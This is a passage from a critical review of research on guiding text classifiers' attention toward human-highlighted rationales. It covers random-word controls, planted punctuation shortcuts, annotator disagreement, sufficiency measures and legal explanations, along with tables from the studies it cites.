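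Stacey and colleagues ran such a control. They shuffled the target attention among the words of each sentence, keeping premise and hypothesis separate. Accuracy fell below that of the unguided classifier, to 89.50% on the SNLI test set, 78.84% on SNLI-hard and about 71% on both MNLI sets. Shuffling within each sentence leaves the total target attention on the premise unchanged. The gain therefore can't come only from making the network attend more to the premise, and the choice of words within each sentence must matter. (The researchers chose the guidance weight and attention heads for the human explanations, which may have put the shuffled version at a disadvantage.)

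### Random words on four datasets

Herrewijnen and colleagues call the random baseline unexplored, which overlooks that control, but they tested it far more widely. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on four datasets:

- **Movies:** 1,472 film reviews with highlights, which the paper calls IMDb.
- **SST:** 6,541 sentences from film reviews.
- **HateXplain:** 14,102 hateful or offensive posts.
- **VAST:** 519 comments for or against a topic such as private schooling.

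The experiments used samples of 100, 200 and 500 texts as well as the full sets, with three random seeds for each version. They compared five explanation losses: attention mass, KL divergence, mean absolute error, mean squared error and order loss. For each text, the random target contained as many words as the annotators had highlighted but excluded the highlighted words where possible, so it directed attention away from the annotators' evidence.

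The next table shows macro F1 for BERT trained on film reviews. The guided scores are averages over the five losses, and the out-of-domain scores are averages over four sets of reviews and opinions from other sources (author's calculations).

| Training reviews | In-domain: unguided | Human highlights | Random words | Out-of-domain: unguided | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
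| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With 500 reviews, human highlights raised in-domain F1 by 0.15, and random words, used as a control, raised it by 0.13. Without that control, the 0.15 gain would look like strong support for guidance. Out of domain, random words did as well as human highlights. With all 1,472 reviews, neither kind of guidance made much difference.

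The results on SST were similar. With 200 sentences, the average F1 was 0.78 whether the targets were human highlights or random words, compared with 0.37 without guidance. With the full dataset, it was 0.91 for human highlights, 0.90 for random words and 0.89 without guidance.

DeBERTa had less to gain from guidance, since it reached an F1 of 0.91 from only 100 film reviews without guidance. When DeBERTa was trained on all the film reviews, guidance made it worse on new kinds of text. On a set of consumer product reviews, for example, guidance with human highlights lowered its F1 from 0.64 to between 0.35 and 0.54, depending on the loss function.

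The researchers also used SHAP to check which words the classifiers relied on. In BERT trained on all of SST, guidance raised the agreement between attention and the highlights from an AUC of 0.49 to 0.74–0.83, but the AUC for SHAP was 0.64 without guidance and 0.60–0.62 with it. Like the non-guided scores of Ferreira and colleagues, the SHAP scores did not show that the classifier had moved toward the annotators' evidence. SHAP scores did agree better with the highlights in classifiers that labelled texts more accurately, whether or not the guidance used human highlights. Learning the task seems to be enough to bring a classifier closer to the annotators.

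### How strong is the control?

The human and random attention targets for film reviews were similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues applied a plain softmax to the mask, which leaves most of the target on words outside it. For a review of average length, about 90% of the target attention is the same in both versions (author's calculation). This affects three of the five losses; the other two, attention mass and order loss, use the mask directly. With all 1,472 reviews, even human guidance barely changed how well BERT's attention matched the highlights. Because the two treatments differ so little, their similar accuracy is less surprising. SST has shorter texts and more highlighting, so its human and random targets differ more, and its result is stronger evidence that random words can help.

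The problem with the comparison to unguided classifiers is instead the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Herrewijnen and colleagues searched for a separate rate for each method and dataset size. With 100 SST sentences, the search resulted in 0.0000001 for unguided BERT and 0.00004 for attention mass. At the lower rate, the network hardly changes during training. F1 was 0.55 without guidance, 0.72 with human highlights and 0.73 with random words, but much of the gain over the unguided classifier may come from the learning rate. The comparison between human and random guidance is fairer because they apparently shared the same settings.

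Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. BERT's in-domain results on HateXplain are all identical to those on SST, so they can't be used as evidence about hate speech. Many DeBERTa results, including standard deviations, are the same for human and random targets. The in-domain test set for VAST has only 21 comments. The finding that random words help therefore depends mainly on BERT's sentiment results.

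### Does guidance work as noise?

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that guidance adds noise to training, which makes overfitting harder. They tested this by shuffling the labels of the training texts. Shuffled labels have no connection to the texts, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

Without guidance, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The guided networks did not overfit, and their loss curves looked much the same whether they were guided by human highlights or random words. This supports the idea that guidance limits memorisation regardless of which words it favours. Noise may not be the cause, though, because guidance adds a second objective that could slow memorisation by competing with the first.

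A loss that encourages the network to spread its attention over all the words in a text did not have this benefit. On the film reviews, BERT trained with this loss scored within 0.01 of unguided BERT at every training size. The benefit may require pulling attention toward particular words, even if the choice of words is arbitrary.

If guidance mainly limits overfitting, training set size could explain why random targets helped here but hurt in Stacey and colleagues' experiment. BERT can easily memorise a few hundred reviews, so an arbitrary second objective may help more than it harms. With 550,000 sentence pairs, overfitting is less of a problem, and an arbitrary target mostly interferes with learning. This is only one possible explanation, since the two studies also differ in task, target and choice of heads.

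### Random regions in images

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) had found a similar effect in visual question answering, where a network answers questions about images. They used VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. A network that ignores the image and gives the answer that was most common in training does badly on the test.

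Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy by training models to have higher gradient scores on image regions that people considered relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with other regions. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Target regions | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
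| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on each pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the targets were not statistically significant. In all versions, accuracy on the training data also fell, from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the network unlearn the usual answers. To test this, they dropped the image regions and added a loss that pushed the scores of all answers toward zero. Accuracy was 48.9% even when they applied this loss to only 1% of the training data.

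The targets had a small effect on which regions most influenced the network's answers. When the targets were relevant regions, the most influential region was more often one people considered important than with the other targets. But this happened in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, and the improvement did not make the networks more accurate.

HINT and SCR guide gradients, so the problem is not limited to attention. However, a network can score higher on VQA-CP by forgetting what it learned about common answers. On a related dataset where the common answers stay the same between training and validation, validation accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% when the network was guided toward relevant regions. Shrestha and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both training and test accuracy, because a network that used the right regions should do well on both.

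### A planted shortcut

Human highlights had a clearer advantage when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data. They altered the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews. They replaced full stops and question marks with exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks with question marks in negative ones. A classifier could then label the altered reviews from punctuation alone.

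The classifiers were tested on reviews with the same shortcut, on clean reviews with their original punctuation, and on reviews with the shortcut reversed, so that positive reviews had question marks. A classifier that follows the punctuation gets the reversed reviews wrong. The random targets never included exclamation or question marks, so human highlights could not do better merely by leaving out the shortcut.

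The table shows macro F1, averaged over three seeds, for classifiers trained with 75% of the reviews altered.

| Loss and target | BERT, clean | BERT, reversed | DeBERTa, clean | DeBERTa, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Attention mass, human | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Attention mass, random | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence, human | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
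| KL divergence, random | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Mean absolute error, human | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Mean absolute error, random | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Mean squared error, human | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Mean squared error, random | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Order loss, human | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Order loss, random | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

With mean squared error, human highlights raised BERT's F1 on clean reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words raised it only to 0.57. Nearly all of this gain came from the content of the highlights, whereas random words had produced most of the gain on the ordinary film reviews. The gap between human and random targets was also large with KL divergence and mean absolute error.

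But BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time on the reversed reviews, where its F1 stayed at or near zero. The highlights seem to have taught it which words express sentiment, and it used those words when the punctuation gave no clear signal. This would help if a shortcut disappeared after deployment, but not if it began to indicate the wrong label.

The DeBERTa results are some evidence of real resistance to shortcuts. With mean absolute error, the model's F1 on reversed reviews rose from 0.05 to 0.37 with human highlights and to 0.20 with random words. It also scored 0.94 on clean reviews, so it had learned the task well. But at an F1 of 0.37, it still usually followed the punctuation.

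The higher score of 0.45 with order loss is less impressive. That classifier did worse than the unguided one on clean reviews and scored only 0.85 on reviews with the original shortcut, compared with 1.00 without guidance. Poor training can raise the score on reversed reviews, because guessing works better there than following the shortcut.

Human highlights had no advantage over random words in several other cases. With order loss, BERT did about as well on clean reviews with random words as with human highlights, and clearly better with random words when half the training reviews were altered (0.85 against 0.75). DeBERTa's scores were the same for both targets with attention mass, KL divergence and mean squared error. The mean squared error figures, however, match on all three test sets at all three levels of alteration, which suggests a copying error.

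Varying the guidance weight, λ, gave further evidence that human highlights help. With half the reviews altered, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that larger values of λ improved performance on reversed reviews much more when the target was human highlights than when it was random words. A benefit that grows with λ is harder to attribute to chance than one found in a single comparison. SHAP again did not reflect the change, so either the shift in reliance was small or SHAP is poor at detecting it.

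Three seeds are few for differences this small, and the standard deviations are unreliable. The values for clean reviews always equal those for reviews with the original shortcut, and the values for human highlights are the same at every level of alteration. For DeBERTa with mean absolute error, the published standard deviation on reversed reviews is 0.24, larger than the 0.17 difference between human and random targets. BERT's improvement on clean reviews is more convincing because it is larger and appears with three different losses.

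This shortcut was also a favourable test for guidance, because annotators highlight phrases for their meaning, which swapping the punctuation barely changes. Guidance toward human highlights would not discourage a shortcut that annotators had highlighted, such as the names of targeted groups in HateXplain.

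## What do annotators' highlights record, and whose are they?

A classifier could rely on exactly the words annotators highlighted and still reason badly, because a highlight doesn't show how the words combine. Different people also highlight different words.

### What a mask leaves out

An annotator labels the phrase "not bad at all" positive and highlights all four words, so the mask is 1 1 1 1. Another annotator labels "not good at all" negative and also highlights every word, which gives the same mask.

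Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. To classify "bad" as negative and "not bad" as positive, it needs a positive weight for "not". But to classify "good" as positive and "not good" as negative, it needs a negative weight for "not". No single weight does both, so a classifier has to learn that "not" reverses the word it applies to. The masks for "not bad" and "not good" are identical, so a network such as BERT has to learn this rule from the labels. A network that misclassifies "not bad at all" as negative can still match the mask perfectly by giving each of the four words a quarter of its attention.

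In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) describe a similar failure with a pair of sentences, one about a man sitting on a couch and the other about him lying down on it. A classifier predicted how the sentences were related, and the annotator highlighted only the two verbs. Deleting the verbs lowered the classifier's confidence in its prediction by 0.999, but keeping only the verbs lowered it by 0.998. The prediction depended on the verbs and also on words the annotator hadn't highlighted.

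### What researchers ask annotators to mark

Highlights also depend on the instructions. For a set of Wikipedia comments, researchers asked annotators to mark every personal attack. For the film reviews in Movies, annotators were not asked to mark all the evidence. In FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, each rationale is one unbroken snippet.

Asking annotators to highlight all the evidence doesn't guarantee a complete rationale. In one Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only the first, and deleting it lowered the classifier's confidence by just 0.001. In a FEVER example, the snippet gave an album's release date but not its title, so the classifier could not connect the snippet alone to a claim about that album.

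Instructions can even make the highlights reveal the label. In e-SNLI, the instructions to annotators differed by label. Annotators highlighted close to 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16% when the relation was neutral. A model given the highlights can therefore predict the label partly from how much text they cover.

For SST, Carton and colleagues used a rule to turn existing sentiment ratings into masks. People had rated every phrase in a sentence from −2 to 2, and the rule selects a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. If people rated "bad" −1.5 and "not bad at all" +0.8, the rule would reject the whole phrase and could select "bad" alone. The mask would then highlight a negative word as the reason for a positive label and omit "not", which reverses that word's meaning.

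### Are the highlighted words enough?

Carton and colleagues tested whether a classifier can predict a text's label from the highlighted words alone. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on six datasets and compared three conditions: training and testing on full texts, training on full texts but testing on highlights, and training and testing on highlights.

On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with the highlighted words than with the full text in at least one of the two highlight conditions. Carton and colleagues considered this a hopeful sign for learning from rationales. They judged the highlights strong for FEVER, Movies and MultiRC (a reading comprehension dataset), mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and the Wikipedia comments.

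The SST result matters because many experiments on guided sentiment classifiers use that dataset. If a classifier does worse when it sees only the words the mask keeps, we should not expect it to improve when forced to rely on them. This may partly explain why Ferreira and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy when forced to follow SST masks.

In five of the six datasets, the highlighted words on their own were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, than for logistic regression or random forests, two simpler methods. A likely reason is that RoBERTa makes more use of context.

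Carton and colleagues then removed randomly chosen words from the highlights. In the sentiment datasets and the Wikipedia comments, the remaining words often still supported the prediction, so many highlighted words were redundant. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the highlighted words depended more on one another, and removing some made the rest less useful.

An explanation loss that treats all highlighted words equally doesn't account for redundancy or interdependence among them. It trains the classifier to attend to more of the redundant words than it needs, and it rewards attention to one half of an interdependent pair even if that half means little without the other.

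### Learning selectively from highlights

If only some highlights are useful, a loss that concentrates on those might work better. Carton, Kanoria and Tan tried this with a two-part model in *What to Learn, and How* (2021). An extractor selects words and, in the basic version, hides the rest from the predictor, which assigns the label.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The second column tests a BERT classifier trained on full texts, using only the words annotators highlighted.

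| Dataset | BERT, full text | Same BERT, highlights only | Two-part model, ordinary loss | Best modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, the human highlights contained useful information, but training the extractor to reproduce them did not help. One reason is that ordinary training penalises leaving out a highlighted word and including an irrelevant one equally, although leaving words out matters more. When the researchers removed words from the highlights, accuracy stayed above the full-text level until about 40% were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

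Some complete highlights also made predictions worse. On MultiRC, BERT predicted the wrong label from the highlights alone in 26% of cases, and it would have labelled 27% of those correctly with the full text. Showing only the highlights corrected about 13% of all predictions and turned about 7% from right to wrong (author's calculations).

The researchers made four changes. They penalised missed words more heavily, selected whole sentences instead of single words, and marked the selected words for the predictor instead of hiding the others. They also used selective supervision, which means they trained the extractor only on highlights from which the predictor could get the right label.

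The best model on each dataset used some or all of the first three changes. The gains on MultiRC and FEVER were statistically significant, but the 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not. All three models let the predictor see the full text, which Carton and colleagues acknowledge gives only a weak guarantee that the predictor uses the selected words. They also tried 72 configurations on MultiRC and FEVER and 36 on e-SNLI, so choosing the best may have inflated the gains.

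Selective supervision made no clear difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points on FEVER and 3.2 on e-SNLI. On FEVER, the extractor's F1 fell from 79.0 to 61.2 even for the useful highlights it was supposed to learn better. The researchers suggest that discarding the other highlights left too little training data. If so, a way of choosing highlights that kept more data might still succeed.

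### Can sufficiency identify useful rationales?

Sufficiency seems like a natural way to choose rationales for training, because if a classifier can predict the label from the highlights alone, they should contain the relevant evidence. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tests this idea on six datasets with four small language models. BERT and ModernBERT are encoders, in which each token can attend to the whole text, while Pythia and GPT-Neo are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

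| Dataset | Task | Share of tokens in the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| AURC-8 | Does the sentence contain an argument? | 41% |
| SST | Is the sentence positive or negative? | 46% |
| HateXplain | Is the post hateful, offensive or normal? | 19% |
| e-SNLI | How do the two sentences relate? | 21% |
| CoNLL-chunk | Does the sentence contain a certain type of phrase? | 1% |
| CoNLL-NER | Does the sentence contain a certain type of name? | 7% |

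Only HateXplain and e-SNLI contain words that people marked as reasons for a label. The researchers built the rationales in the other datasets from existing annotations. In CoNLL-NER, for example, the rationale for "this sentence mentions a person" is the person's name. There is less room to disagree about that rationale than about which words to highlight in a hateful post.

The researchers made several versions of some datasets, for a total of 14 tasks. For each task and model, they measured how well the model could predict which tokens belonged to the rationale, and whether guiding its last-layer attention improved classification. They trained each classifier with three random seeds.

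On average, guidance improved F1 in six of the 14 tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. That is 27 of 56 cases, about what chance would produce if guidance had no effect. The improvement was consistent across resampled runs in only ten cases, five of them with BERT (author's calculations). This check is rough because there were only three seeds.

Guidance helped most clearly with BERT on AURC-8, where it improved F1 by 14% when the test sentences covered new topics, but by only 1% when the topics were the same as in training. Neither decoder benefited in either setting, and ModernBERT had only a small, inconsistent gain on familiar topics. The researchers used a fixed weight for the attention loss across all tasks, so guidance may have been too weak or too strong in some of them.

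Sufficiency did not predict these results well. BERT tended to gain more from guidance on datasets with more sufficient rationales, but the correlation across the six datasets was not significant (p = 0.33). For the other models it was weak or absent. Sufficiency also had no clear link to how easily a model could identify the rationale tokens.

For individual texts, less sufficient rationales went with better predictions in most cases, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They compared the tenth of texts with the least sufficient rationales, where removing the unhighlighted context reduced the model's confidence most, with the tenth where it reduced confidence least or raised it. For guided BERT on new argument topics, the difference was 62 percentage points.

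Part of this pattern follows from the formula. The researchers calculate sufficiency for the correct label, not the predicted one. Sufficiency can be 0.7 only if the unguided classifier used for the calculation gives that label a probability of at least 0.7 from the full text, so it must have classified the text correctly. With two labels, a value of −0.7 means that it classified the text incorrectly. The same texts are usually easy for guided and unguided classifiers, so the guided one would tend to follow this pattern too.

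*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* concludes that sufficiency mainly captures how the surrounding context affects the prediction, and calls it "contextual impact" instead. As with SRA's negative scores, a good value may reflect the rest of the text more than the highlighted words, so sufficiency is a poor guide to choosing training rationales.

### What happens when annotators disagree?

*Disagreeing Rationales* reports how much annotators agreed using Krippendorff's α:

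α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. For highlights, α is 0.49 on the English posts in HateXplain and 0.62 on the Portuguese posts in HateBRXplain, so annotators disagreed about half as often as expected by chance in the first and 38% as often in the second. For labels, α is 0.42 on HateXplain and 0.75 on HateBRXplain.

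In the paper's example, three people annotated a post attacking supporters of immigration. The first highlighted six words, the second eight and the third five. The table shows how the target attention for each word depends on the method used to merge these highlights. Each method's targets are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Words | Votes | All three agree | Majority | Union | Soft average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
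| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| illegal, liberal | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Only the soft average preserves how many annotators highlighted each word, but it can't show whether the second annotator saw something the others missed or marks more words in general.

The three annotators also highlighted reasons for different labels, since the second called the post offensive and the other two called it hate speech. "Idiot" may be a good reason to call a post offensive but a poor reason to call it hate speech. Merging the highlights mixes reasons for both labels, even when the training label is only "hate speech".

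*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compares two ways of merging annotators' highlights on HateXplain. The union of the highlights was more sufficient than the words on which all annotators agreed, and guiding classifiers toward it mostly worked better. The better performance fits Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words do more harm than extra ones. The greater sufficiency is less surprising, because the union keeps more of the post. In contrast, only the stricter rule raised accuracy in the 2022 study *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*.

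Disagreement between annotators also limits what token F1 can measure. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports an average IoU between annotators of 0.35 for one dataset and 0.67 for the other. The text names HateBRXplain twice, but the order suggests that the lower value belongs to HateXplain. These averages correspond to a token F1 of at most 0.52 and 0.80, so SRA's 0.651 on HateXplain is higher than annotators would score against one another.

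This doesn't mean that SRA explains hate speech better than a person does. A majority mask leaves out words that only one person marked, so it can be easier to match than an individual's highlights. In the immigration example, the majority mask has a token F1 of 1.00 against the first annotator, 0.71 against the second and 0.91 against the third. A classifier that reproduced the majority mask would get a perfect score but match only one of the three annotators exactly.

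People also disagree when asked to rate explanations. In the paper's rating study, five people rated the plausibility of the words highlighted in a post complaining about girls joining the Boy Scouts. On a scale from 1 to 5, two gave a 4, and the others gave a 3, a 2 and a 1.

### The "random" rationales

*Disagreeing Rationales* also trains SRA on the union of the highlights and on what it calls random rationales. On HateXplain, the random version did about as well as the majority version on two of the three plausibility measures.

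| Training rationale | HateXplain: IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |

The paper defines its random rationales only as "tokens randomly sampled". It doesn't state how many tokens the sample includes, or whether they come from the whole post or from words that annotators had marked. It is also unclear which human mask the paper uses to score the explanations. Without these details, it's unclear whether arbitrary words can teach a classifier to highlight what people highlight, which would be a striking result.

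If the sample came from the marked words, the result would show only that incomplete human highlights still work on HateXplain. If it came from the whole post, a token F1 of 0.635 would be hard to explain, since highlighting every word scores about 0.38. So this experiment can't serve as a random-word control like those used to test accuracy.

The majority version's scores are identical to those that Eilertsen and colleagues published, so they apparently come from that earlier study. This further weakens the comparison with the new versions, which were each trained only once and, on HateXplain, used a different method of extracting attention.

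The Portuguese results suggest that such differences matter. Two experts annotated each comment, so under SRA's usual voting rule the majority mask would match the union. Yet their token F1 scores are 0.745 and 0.556, respectively. Either the majority rule was stricter on this dataset, or something other than the training rationale caused much of the drop.

### Whose highlights does the classifier follow?

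Disagreement may reflect differences between groups as well as individual habits. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, a 2023 paper by Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, collected highlights for sentiment and common-sense tasks, along with the annotators' age and ethnicity. The groups differed systematically in what they highlighted, and the language models' explanations tended to best match the highlights of older and white annotators.

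A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose one annotator in three recognises a coded insult because people have used it against her, and the other two don't know the term. The majority mask then gives the word a 0, and many explanation losses would push the classifier's attention away from it, even though it is the word that makes the post hateful. Ignoring the word would also raise the classifier's token F1, which is computed against the same mask.

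In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) group HateXplain posts by the people the posts target, such as women, refugees or Jewish people. They do not compare groups of annotators. For each of eight target groups, they use AUPRC to measure how well explanations agree with the highlights. Their fairness gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages.

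With integrated gradients, they report a gap of 0.08 for BERT and 0.03 for their own model. But BERT is not a fair baseline, because their model is built on RoBERTa. Their model also has a component that learns to predict which words annotators highlighted, and an adversary that learns to identify the targeted group from the network's internal vector. The rest of the network learns to remove that information from the vector.

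A second experiment uses RoBERTa throughout and separates the two additions.

| Training | AUPRC, integrated gradients | AUPRC, SHAP | Gap, integrated gradients | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| Labels and highlights | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| Labels and adversary | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Learning to predict highlights raised AUPRC by 0.03 with both explanation methods, although the loss did not directly train either one. But it narrowed the fairness gap by only 0.006, while the adversary alone narrowed it by more than 0.02, so most of the fairness gain did not come from the highlights.

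The figures should be read with caution because some of the tables are inconsistent. RoBERTa trained on labels alone has an accuracy of 69.2% in one table and 74.8% in another. BERT's scores with integrated gradients are 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, a difference of 0.11, but the reported gap is 0.08.

The gap is also hard to interpret. Random explanations get a higher AUPRC when annotators highlight a larger share of the text, so if annotators mark more words in posts about women than in posts about refugees, a gap can appear even when the classifier treats both groups alike. Talukdar and colleagues could check this by comparing each group's score with the score random explanations get on the same posts. Even a gap of zero would not show whether the highlights represent the judgment of the people targeted.

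### Reasons that don't fit into highlighted words

In law, a single word is rarely enough to state a reason. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested explanations of a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They did not train the classifier on rationales, so their study concerns what experts accept as a reason, not the effects of such training.

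Two methods, MaRC and ISR, extracted passages from ten cases. MaRC learns a mask that keeps the text the classifier needs, while ISR chooses among several attribution methods for each case. One legal expert also selected passages by hand. A second expert then read each set of passages without the rest of the case and judged whether they supported a violation and were enough to establish one.

ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's did in seven. Yet MaRC had the best scores on normalised sufficiency (0.61) and comprehensiveness (0.78), so words can strongly affect a classifier's prediction without giving a lawyer a reason to accept it.

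Many extracted passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", or pieces of dates. This is partly because Namazov and colleagues set ISR's minimum length at five tokens, and many of its passages in their printed example are about that long. The study also covered only ten cases, and one expert judged the results. The disagreement in its title is between an expert and the extraction methods, not among experts.

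The first expert usually selected whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages that kept the order of events. These selections totaled 3,959 tokens, fewer than MaRC's 5,183, but the second expert found them far more sufficient. A mask of such a passage would give every word a 1, including dates and connecting words, without showing which fact mattered under which legal rule. The first expert also knew in advance which article the Court had found to be violated. The highlights therefore record how a lawyer would justify a known outcome, which may differ from how the same lawyer would decide an open case.
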